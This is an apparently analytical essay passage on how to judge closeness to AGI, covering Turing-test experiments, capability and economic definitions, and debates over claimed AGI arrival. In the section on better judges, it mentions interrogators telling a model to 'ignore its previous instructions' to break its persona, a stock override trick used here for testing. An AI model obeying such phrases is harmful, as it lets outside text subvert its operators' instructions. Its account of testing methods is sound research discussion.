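ELIZA's score shows that Samotsvety's numerical rule is a weak criterion by itself. With six judges, six confederates and a 23% chance of beating each confederate, ELIZA would pass about half the time if every comparison were independent. If each judge were instead fooled in all of their comparisons or in none, it would pass about one time in seven. Nobody thinks ELIZA is close to AGI, so passing under this rule is evidence of near-AGI only if the judges are much better than the ones who judged ELIZA.

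Jones and Bergen then ran a second experiment with longer conversations, in which 205 online workers talked for 15 minutes, with a median of 22 messages per conversation. GPT-5 won 59% of its games and LLaMa 56%, while ELIZA fell to 17%. The extra ten minutes helped people recognise ELIZA but did not bring their accuracy against the language models above chance.

A stricter version of Turing's game had the opposite result, and GPT-4-Turbo failed badly by Turing's standard. Temtsin and colleagues set no time limit and ran 37 games with the model and 37 with a man imitating a woman. The interrogators identified the model in all but one game, after about 14 minutes on average, but identified the man only 43% of the time.

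The missing time limit is unlikely to explain the difference, because longer games in this study were not significantly more accurate. The model was older, and it was instructed to answer formally in at most two sentences and to add grammatical errors. GPT-4.5's persona was much more convincing. The two experiments suggest that the result depends heavily on the persona, which has little to do with how much work a model can do.

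Wellyanto and colleagues made the task harder by having a machine imitate a particular person. They gave a language model ten years of one researcher's messages and had the researcher's friends and colleagues question it for up to ten minutes. The interrogators chose the model in 7 of 10 rounds against a friend who was also imitating the researcher, but chose the researcher in 13 of 20 rounds against the model. With so few rounds, neither result differs clearly from chance. The rules also banned the most revealing questions, such as what the interrogator had given the researcher for a birthday.

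### What better judges would change

The five-minute games left little room for difficult questions. A typical game had eight messages of at most 300 characters each. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games but tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The reasons they gave for their verdicts were mostly about style and the flow of the conversation. A commenter on the forum post *Large language models pass the Turing test* objected to calling this a pass.

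The most accurate interrogators typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, a common trick for breaking a language model out of its role. Jones and Bergen could not tell whether these tricks improved accuracy or whether skilled interrogators happened to use them. Experts would know many more such tricks and could try most of them in two hours.

There is direct evidence that the interrogators missed clues. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) gave automatic judges 557 pairs of conversations from the five-minute experiment and asked them to pick the one with the human witness in each pair. The original interrogators had been right 54.6% of the time. GPTZero, a commercial program that detects AI-written text, was right 89.4% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 77.9%.

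The better judges had different weaknesses. When the machine had a persona, Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell to 59%, and the original human interrogators were right only 40% of the time, worse than guessing. The persona barely changed GPTZero's accuracy, but GPTZero identified ELIZA only 59% of the time because ELIZA does not write like a language model. Claude Opus 4.6 identified ELIZA every time. Hager and colleagues caution that the judges were newer than the models they judged and may have seen text from those models in training.

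They also found that longer conversations were not consistently easier to judge. This fits the 15-minute result and suggests that the two-hour requirement is useful mainly because of what an expert could do with the time. A judge who spent two hours on small talk might do no better than one who spent five minutes on it. Jones and Bergen list expert judges, rewards for accuracy, practice with feedback and tests of an hour or more as future work. GPT-4.5's 73% shows that it could fool ordinary people in short conversations, but we won't know whether it could pass an adversarial test until somebody runs one with these changes.

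### Why a conversation might reveal generality

A judge can choose each question after hearing the previous answer, which the writer of a fixed benchmark cannot do. In two hours, an expert could ask for a proof, invent a card game and play it, ask why a joke isn't funny, and check whether the participant still stands by a claim from the first ten minutes. A system with many unconnected skills would soon be asked a question that none of them covered. Gato's conversation was often superficial or wrong, so a judge would soon have identified it as a machine.

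When Turing proposed the test, he thought that questions and answers could bring in almost any field of human activity. A trader in Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* similarly argues that a system short of true AGI is unlikely to pass a long, informed, adversarial test, and has bet on it. Another participant there calls the Metaculus and Kurzweil–Kapor versions of the test useless.

Samotsvety's choice of opponent, a confederate with experts on call, strengthens the argument. In the five-minute games, one of the more reliable signs of a human was not knowing something that any AI would know, so a model had to pretend to be ignorant. A confederate who can consult experts can answer advanced questions in many fields. Broad knowledge therefore no longer identifies the machine, and the judges can ask much harder questions without the humans failing them too.

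### Able to do the work, but easy to unmask

Samotsvety acknowledged that judges might still unmask an AI long after it had become very capable and economically valuable. A model might write excellent contracts but give itself away by answering in two seconds, being too patient or never making a typing error. An employer wouldn't mind any of these traits and would welcome some of them. Jones and Bergen had to delay their models' messages to make the timing look human.

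GPTZero's success is an extreme case of the same problem. It judges text by how probable each word is, so it can expose a machine without finding anything the machine cannot do. The Kurzweil–Kapor rules probably exclude such tools, because they define a human as someone whose intelligence has not been enhanced by a machine, including an external computer. But an informed judge could learn to notice some of the same patterns unaided.

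*Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026) cites critics who have made this complaint since 1981, arguing that success depends more on human culture and style than on general ability. Jones and Bergen nearly agree, suggesting that the test now measures "humanlikeness" rather than intelligence. In their experiment, interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be human more often than they did the real people, so it must have matched their idea of a person better than the real people did. That idea will change as people get used to AI.

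Developers also have little reason to prepare a model for the test. A language model without special instructions fails at once by saying that it is an AI. Users generally want to be told this, and the EU's AI Act has rules about disclosing it. A model could therefore do most office work for years before anyone trained it to pass as a person for two hours.

### Able to pass, but not to do the work

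Conversely, a system could pass the test without being able to complete long projects, which is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to use the test as a sign of near-AGI. A two-hour conversation cannot include a week-long project. A judge can ask how the participant would migrate a company's accounts to new software, but a good plan doesn't show that the participant could carry it out, notice days later that a step had gone wrong, and repair the damage.

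The judge also cannot solve this by setting a bigger task, because a question separates people from machines only if people can answer it in the time allowed. The professionals in OpenAI's GDPval needed 404 minutes for an average task, more than three times the length of the whole test, so a confederate could not finish such a task either. Judges therefore cannot see failures that appear only after many hours of work, like those of computer-use agents on the longest workflows.

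A model passed the short test while even the best models still failed at much computer work. When Jones and Bergen released their result for GPT-4.5 in early 2025, the best models could complete software tasks of about an hour half the time. That October, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index completed 2.5% of freelance projects to a client's standard. Expert judges would probably have identified GPT-4.5 as a machine, but they could not have directly measured either ability through conversation.

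A commenter on *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* raised both objections and added that an AI could pass the test and still have little economic effect, because regulation held it back or it cost more than the people it would replace. The commenter wanted forecasts of economic growth instead.

The tournament's forecasters seem to have seen a similar gap. The superforecasters gave a 50% chance that a system would meet their four criteria, including the two-hour test, by 2060. In a survey after the tournament, they gave only a 13% chance that by 2070 AI could replace human labour fully and cheaply, or would transform the world to a similar degree. Not all of them answered the survey, it offered no reward for accuracy, and Hadshar notes that their answers were inconsistent in other ways. Still, the difference is too large to be explained by wording, and it implies that they expected a system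 to pass the test long before it could take over most jobs.

### Reading the definition "in spirit"

Samotsvety knew its definition was imperfect and told its forecasters to interpret it "in spirit" instead of literally. A forecaster could then disregard a failure caused only by typing too fast, and presumably also a pass on a technicality. This instruction addresses many of the objections above, and it probably brought the forecasts closer to what readers wanted to know.

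But the forecasts became harder to check. If a model fails the literal test in 2030 while doing most office work, two forecasters could both follow the instruction and still disagree about whether it counts as AGI. Some of the 26-year spread in their medians may come from different ideas of what the spirit was. Jotto999's criticism of AGI forecasts, that people must be able to agree afterwards whether the event happened, applies fully here.

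Barnett's strong AGI question adds requirements that conversation alone cannot meet. The robot task excludes a system that can only converse, but it also excludes one that could do every desk job but cannot do physical work. Even with these additions, the question may be too weak. In April 2026 a Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, gave a 76% chance that its creator would not feel comfortable calling the first qualifying system an AGI. The creator worried that a rigid model, unable to develop new abilities for itself, might meet every condition. Only seven people had traded in the market, so the price is weak evidence of what forecasters in general believe.

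## Other criteria for being close to AGI

Most criteria that don't rely on conversation concern the work a system can do, the abilities it has, or its effect on the world. A system can meet one and fall far short of another, so people in late 2026 can look at the same models and disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

### Outperforming people at most valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues reviewed this and eight other definitions for Google DeepMind in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023). They liked its focus on what a system can do rather than how it works, and thought economic value was a possible measure. But they noted that some signs of intelligence have no clear economic value, and that law or public opinion may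 keep a system from doing valuable work it is capable of.

The word "most" also leaves open which tasks to count. By Epoch AI's classification, people could do about 34% of US job tasks remotely. A system that did all of those better than people would easily meet the definition if physical work is excluded, but not if every task counts, because it couldn't lay bricks or take blood. Morris and colleagues suspect that OpenAI did not mean to include physical work, because it closed its robotics division in 2021.

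OpenAI's contract with Microsoft once tied revenue payments and access to research to the arrival of AGI, according to *多位行业领袖宣布AGI到来，AI能力测量单位从模型转向系统* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. From October 2025, a panel of independent experts would have had to confirm any announcement by OpenAI that AGI had arrived. In April 2026 the companies replaced the AGI condition with fixed dates, 2030 for the payments and 2032 for Microsoft's licence. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, mention reports that the two companies had also considered defining AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. They object that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent.

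Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a test with a clearer pass mark, in which an AI has several months to turn $100,000 into $1 million. Morris and colleagues worry about how a system might behave if profit were its only goal. Current systems may have trouble avoiding a loss. An AI system that ran a small shop in San Francisco lost $62,000 in four months, fell behind on the rent and granted staff leave indiscriminately, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026).

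### The drop-in remote worker

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularised the idea of a drop-in remote worker, an AI system that a company could take on like a new remote employee. The creator of a Manifold market on the year of AGI adopted this as the criterion and worked out some of the details with participants. It must commonly make sense for an employer to use the system instead of hiring somebody. A system that is both slower and more expensive than a person doesn't count, however good its work, but one that is slower and much cheaper might, as might one that is more expensive and much faster.

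The creator suggested checking whether employers hiring for remote jobs generally prefer AI, excluding those who choose people for legal reasons or publicity. That exception is sensible but makes the check harder, because somebody has to guess what employers would do without those reasons. The creator also wanted to set the bar at a typical college-educated worker in a rich country, since AI may replace the lowest-paid and least skilled workers first.

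A participant posted a more precise list of conditions drafted by Claude 3.7. One is that the system completes at least 90% of its tasks with no more supervision than an average worker needs. If a person redoes every failure from scratch, 90% is also the lowest success rate at which delegation could make work ten times faster.

### Days of work set by a judge

Ng (2026), a computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain, proposes a "Turing-AGI Test" in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*. A machine passes if it does several days of work as well as a skilled professional, and it doesn't have to pretend to be human. Each gets a computer with internet access, a browser and a video-calling program. A judge designs the work without revealing it in advance. For example, the judge might train both as call-centre operators, then give them feedback as they take calls.

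The judge invents the work, so developers can't tune a model to it as they can to a published benchmark. The training period would also show whether the system can learn a job it has not done before. Ng would be happy if every system failed the first competition, because that would reduce the hype around AGI.

Ng doesn't say how many jobs a system has to pass, and a good call-centre operator may be bad at bookkeeping. If a judge picked 20 kinds of computer work at random and the system passed them all, we could be 95% confident that it could do at least 86% of such work. At three days per job, the tests would take 60 working days, and the organisers would have to find a skilled person for each of the 20 jobs.

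### A tenfold speed-up as the threshold

No published definition of AGI appears to use a tenfold speed-up as its threshold. A tenfold speed-up on a single task would be a very poor threshold, because spreadsheets can provide that and are not close to AGI.

A tenfold speed-up is much harder to achieve for a whole job than for a single task, because of Amdahl's law. A tool that does one thing well can't make a job ten times faster unless the job consists almost entirely of that thing, as it did for people employed to do calculations before electronic computers. A tenfold speed-up across most computer-based jobs would therefore be good evidence that a system is broadly capable.

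A system could be an AGI and still not make computer work ten times faster if it were too expensive to use all day or if people insisted on checking everything it did.

### Levels of performance and generality

Morris and colleagues propose rating performance and generality separately. They call a system general if it can do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The table gives their 2023 examples.

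| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None |
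| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None |

A general system's level is the standard it reaches on most cognitive tasks, so excelling at a few doesn't raise it. The system is compared only with people who have the relevant skill; for example, its written English is compared with that of fluent writers. Morris and colleagues think that "Competent AGI" is closest to what most people have meant by AGI.

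Gato doesn't fit any level in the table. Level 0 is for things that are not AI, such as a calculator, and Level 1 starts at the ability of an unskilled person, which Gato did not reach in most Atari games or in conversation. The table would need another row for Kokotajlo's "sub-human-level AGI".

The framework has no agreed list of cognitive tasks, so two people can rate the same system differently. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that the percentiles need to be specified more fully, and that the choice of benchmarks is still tied to the laboratory that wrote the framework. There is no set procedure for changing the percentiles or the benchmarks. According to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also criticize the framework for classifying every system as either narrow or general. They propose five degrees of generality instead.

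In March 2026, Google DeepMind proposed a way to measure how close a system is to AGI. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties, including attention, learning, reasoning and social cognition. The system and a group of people would do the same private tasks, several for each faculty, under the same conditions. The system's score on a faculty would be the percentage of people it beats, so it would get ten scores instead of a single level.

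The human baseline is easier to beat here than in the earlier framework, because the sample would represent all adults who finished secondary school. A system could beat most of them at reasoning and still be a poor tax adviser. So far, Burnell and colleagues have published profiles only for three imaginary systems, partly because good tests of learning, attention, social cognition and awareness of one's own thinking are scarce.

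### Ten abilities and one score

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI with the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They assess ten abilities taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of data on human intelligence tests. Each ability is worth 10% of an "AGI Score" and is divided into smaller parts. Mathematics, for instance, consists of arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus, at 2% each. Graders test a model on the tasks and award points, and a score of 100% means AGI.

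| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated rule from feedback | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list and reverse it | 2% | 4% |
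| Long-term memory storage | Recall what somebody said yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Write down a recorded talk | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy a text against the clock | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

There seems to be no official score for a newer model. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still uses the scores in the original table.

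Adding up the points lets a high score in mathematics make up for a lack of memory storage. But Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine, which its weakest part holds back. If they had multiplied the ten scores instead of adding them, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both have scored zero, because neither could store new memories. If they had left out memory storage, GPT-5 would have scored 57 out of 90, or 63%. They warn that a system with a total of 90% and no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing every individual score.

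Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the score is also a poor measure of a system's ability to do people's jobs. For example, a sense of rhythm and musical judgment together are worth as many points as arithmetic. They define a separate economic threshold, "Replacement AI", as AI that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

### Growth in world output

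Some criteria concern only AI's effects on the world, not its abilities. A common definition of transformative AI is AI with at least as profound an effect as the Industrial Revolution. Hadshar gives a measurable version, which the Forecasting Research Institute used in the survey after its tournament. Under this version, transformative AI has arrived if world output in a year exceeds 115% of the highest output in any earlier full year. Comparing output with its earlier peak prevents a recovery from counting. If output fell from 100 to 80 and returned to 100 a year later, it would grow by 25% but not meet the criterion.

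World output usually grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in 23 years. At 15% a year, it would double in five. Such a change would be obvious, although the statistics would confirm it only after the year ended. Growth from any cause would meet the criterion as worded, so someone would still have to show that AI was responsible.

The surveyed superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance of such growth by 2070, compared with 13% for AI that could cheaply replace human labour or change the world as deeply. The experts gave 16% and 25%. Both groups evidently thought AI could become able to do people's work without output growing this fast.

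There are good reasons for that view. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) points out that a general technology changes society only if it keeps improving, spreads through the economy and leads to further inventions. Laws, habits and the weak links in Jones and Tonetti's model can slow this process. Even in the model's fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% in 2040, which is still below the threshold.

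Transformative AI could also come before AGI. AI that made every researcher and engineer much more productive might raise growth to 15% while they still did part of the work. Some narrow systems could also change the world for the worse. Hendrycks and colleagues say that AI able to design pandemic-causing pathogens or attack power grids could arrive before AGI. The harm would lower output, so these systems wouldn't count as transformative under a criterion based on growth.

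### The criteria applied

In the table, "not met" includes cases where a system clearly falls short even though nobody has formally tested it. "Not tested" means the outcome is in doubt.

| Criterion | Gato | Strongest models, late 2026 | Reason for the late-2026 mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Not met | Not met | Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8% of freelance projects to a client's standard |
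| Drop-in remote worker | Not met | Not met | Employers still hire people for most remote jobs |
| Ng's test | Not met | Not tested | No published trial |
| Tenfold speed-up, some tasks | Not met | Met | Estimates of up to 13 times at METR |
| Tenfold speed-up, most computer-based jobs | Not met | Not met | No trial has found an average near ten |
| Emerging AGI | Not met | Met | ChatGPT already had this rating in 2023 |
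| Competent AGI | Not met | Not tested | No agreed set of tasks |
| Above the human median in ten faculties | Not met | Not tested | Several of the tests don't exist yet |
| AGI Score of 100% | Not met | Not tested | The latest official score is GPT-5's 57% |
| World output 15% above its earlier peak | Not met | Not met | Growth is nowhere near this rate |

The first mark for late 2026 is the easiest to dispute. Someone who thinks GDPval's tasks are typical of valuable work could argue from GPT-5.5's score of 84.9% that the charter's definition is nearly met. In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) concluded that GPT-6 Astra had not been shown to be superior at most such work and called it "proto-AGI", the same compromise that a LessWrong participant had proposed for Gato.

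Of the untested criteria, Competent AGI looks the most likely to be within reach. The best models already match skilled people on many coding and writing tasks. The main doubt is whether they can learn new skills as well as a typical skilled adult.

### The Riemann hypothesis and the single scale

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed a hypothesis about the zeros of a function closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. A proof made with AI settled the hypothesis in November 2026. One would expect such an achievement to move AI far up any scale of intelligence.

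It adds nothing to the score on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, because the mathematics tasks there stop at calculus and GPT-5 already had all ten points. Under Levels of AGI, it would support a very high narrow rating in mathematics but wouldn't change the general rating, which depends on most tasks. Meanwhile, the agents that XLANG Lab tested in mid-2026 had trouble closing a moving advertisement.

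Two made-up profiles show why no choice of scale can solve this. Suppose a person scores 3 out of 10 for mathematics and 9 for learning on the job, while an AI system scores 10 and 1. Neither is at least as good as the other at both. To rank them, somebody has to choose a weight w for mathematics, which leaves 1 − w for learning:

- AI system: 10w + 1(1 − w) = 1 + 9w
- Person: 3w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 6w

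The AI system ranks higher if w is greater than 8/15, or about 0.53. A mathematics institute might reasonably choose a higher weight, and a law firm a lower one.

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* questions the assumption that intelligences can be ranked along a line. It notes that predictions of exponential growth in intelligence depend on such a ranking, because they need a single quantity that grows. The phrase "close to AGI" depends on the same assumption. A system can be far beyond people in one ability and far behind in another, and its average distance from human level doesn't show whether the last gap will take one year or twenty to close.

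### Has AGI already arrived?

The computer scientists Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that existing language models were already AGI because they could discuss so many subjects and attempt so many tasks. Morris and colleagues replied that breadth isn't enough if a system can't reliably do arithmetic or write correct code.

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks made the case again in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature*, 2026), with much stronger models as evidence. They start from a common informal definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They argue that it would be unfair to demand perfection or universal mastery from a machine, because no individual person can do all these tasks and experts make mistakes in their own fields. People also judge one another's intelligence by behaviour.

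They then sort the evidence into three tiers, which Johnson describes in an article for the University of California. The first is ordinary conversation and basic literacy. The second includes gold-medal performance at olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people ever achieve. They concluded in February 2026 that the best models had reached the first two tiers, and that this was more than anyone asks of a person. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis arguably puts AI in the third tier, at least in mathematics.

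Industry leaders made similar announcements that September, after the release of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era", and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia supplied the chips for training Astra, wrote that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither named a definition or a test. When a reporter asked Brockman whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler (2026) took this to mean that AGI had become a marketing term.

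The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected to the starting definition in the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. He argued that a large enough look-up table could in principle answer every typed question correctly, but nobody would call it intelligent, so it is fair to consider how a machine produces its answers. This is a good argument against defining intelligence by behaviour alone. It is less convincing as a description of current models, because nobody could have stored a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in a table before the proof existed. It also has no bearing on work, since the table's answers would be useful to an employer whether or not it was intelligent.

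Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argue that Chen and colleagues confuse high test scores with flexibility. Developers train models for the tests, and the models can then perform worse in real settings that differ only slightly from those tests. The paper describes an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. Their verdicts often matched, but when the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgment while the models still answered confidently.

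Part of their case now looks weak. They played down AI's proofs of some open problems, arguing that the proofs recombined known techniques and that a few of the problems had stayed open mainly because they were obscure. That argument would not apply to the Riemann hypothesis. In 2022 Gary Marcus, one of the three, also proposed five tasks for recognising AGI. One was to translate ordinary mathematical proofs into symbolic form, which current models can do. Another was to cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, which would exclude any system without a body.

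They also say that AGI originally meant robust competence in unfamiliar situations, and that economic definitions have since weakened the term. But doing people's work was part of the idea from the beginning. Morris and colleagues trace the first use of the term to the physicist Mark Gubrud, who in 1997 described systems that could be used in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence.

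### Lasting memory and long projects

The objection that progress in 2026 has weakened least is that models don't keep learning. A new employee makes mistakes in the first week, remembers the corrections and needs much less help by the third month. A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so it begins each task with whatever is in its instructions and notes. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that long contexts and search tools can compensate for this, but fail when a task needs weeks of accumulated experience.

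Chen and colleagues respond to a related objection, that models need far more training data than people do. They argue that a chess master who took ten years to reach that standard plays as well as one who took a single year. This is true of a finished skill, but *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* argues that general intelligence consists in learning fast. It gives the example of AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the video game StarCraft II. People who lost to AlphaStar could study how it played, find its weaknesses and start winning. Much office work also requires fast learning because clients, rules and colleagues change, and a worker who took ten years to adjust to each change would be of little use.

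Tests of GPT-6 Astra provide evidence for both sides. In ARC-AGI-3, an agent has to work out the aim and rules of unfamiliar puzzle worlds without instructions. The AGI Society reports that the same Astra model scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests, so a large part of what looked like missing intelligence was the loss of its earlier reasoning. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system for this reason, although they admit that this is a little like calling a person more intelligent for having a calculator. However, Huxiu reports that Astra invented an efficient notation for these environments but did not carry it over between tasks.

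Reliability over long projects is the other serious gap. Huxiu reports that Astra can work alone for about 12 hours if a 50% success rate is acceptable, but for only 70 minutes if it has to succeed 80% of the time. Those two figures imply about 18 minutes at 90%, assuming the type of success curve that METR uses. A project of five 70-minute stages, each with an independent 80% chance of success, would succeed only about a third of the time.

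Chen and colleagues are right that making mistakes on long projects doesn't disqualify people from general intelligence. But people usually notice their mistakes and go back to fix them, which the agents in XLANG Lab's study seldom did. A commenter on the Daily Nous post made a similar point about knowledge. A philosophy professor can say roughly which of their answers are likely to be weak, so a listener knows what to check. If a model can't do that, somebody has to check all of its work.
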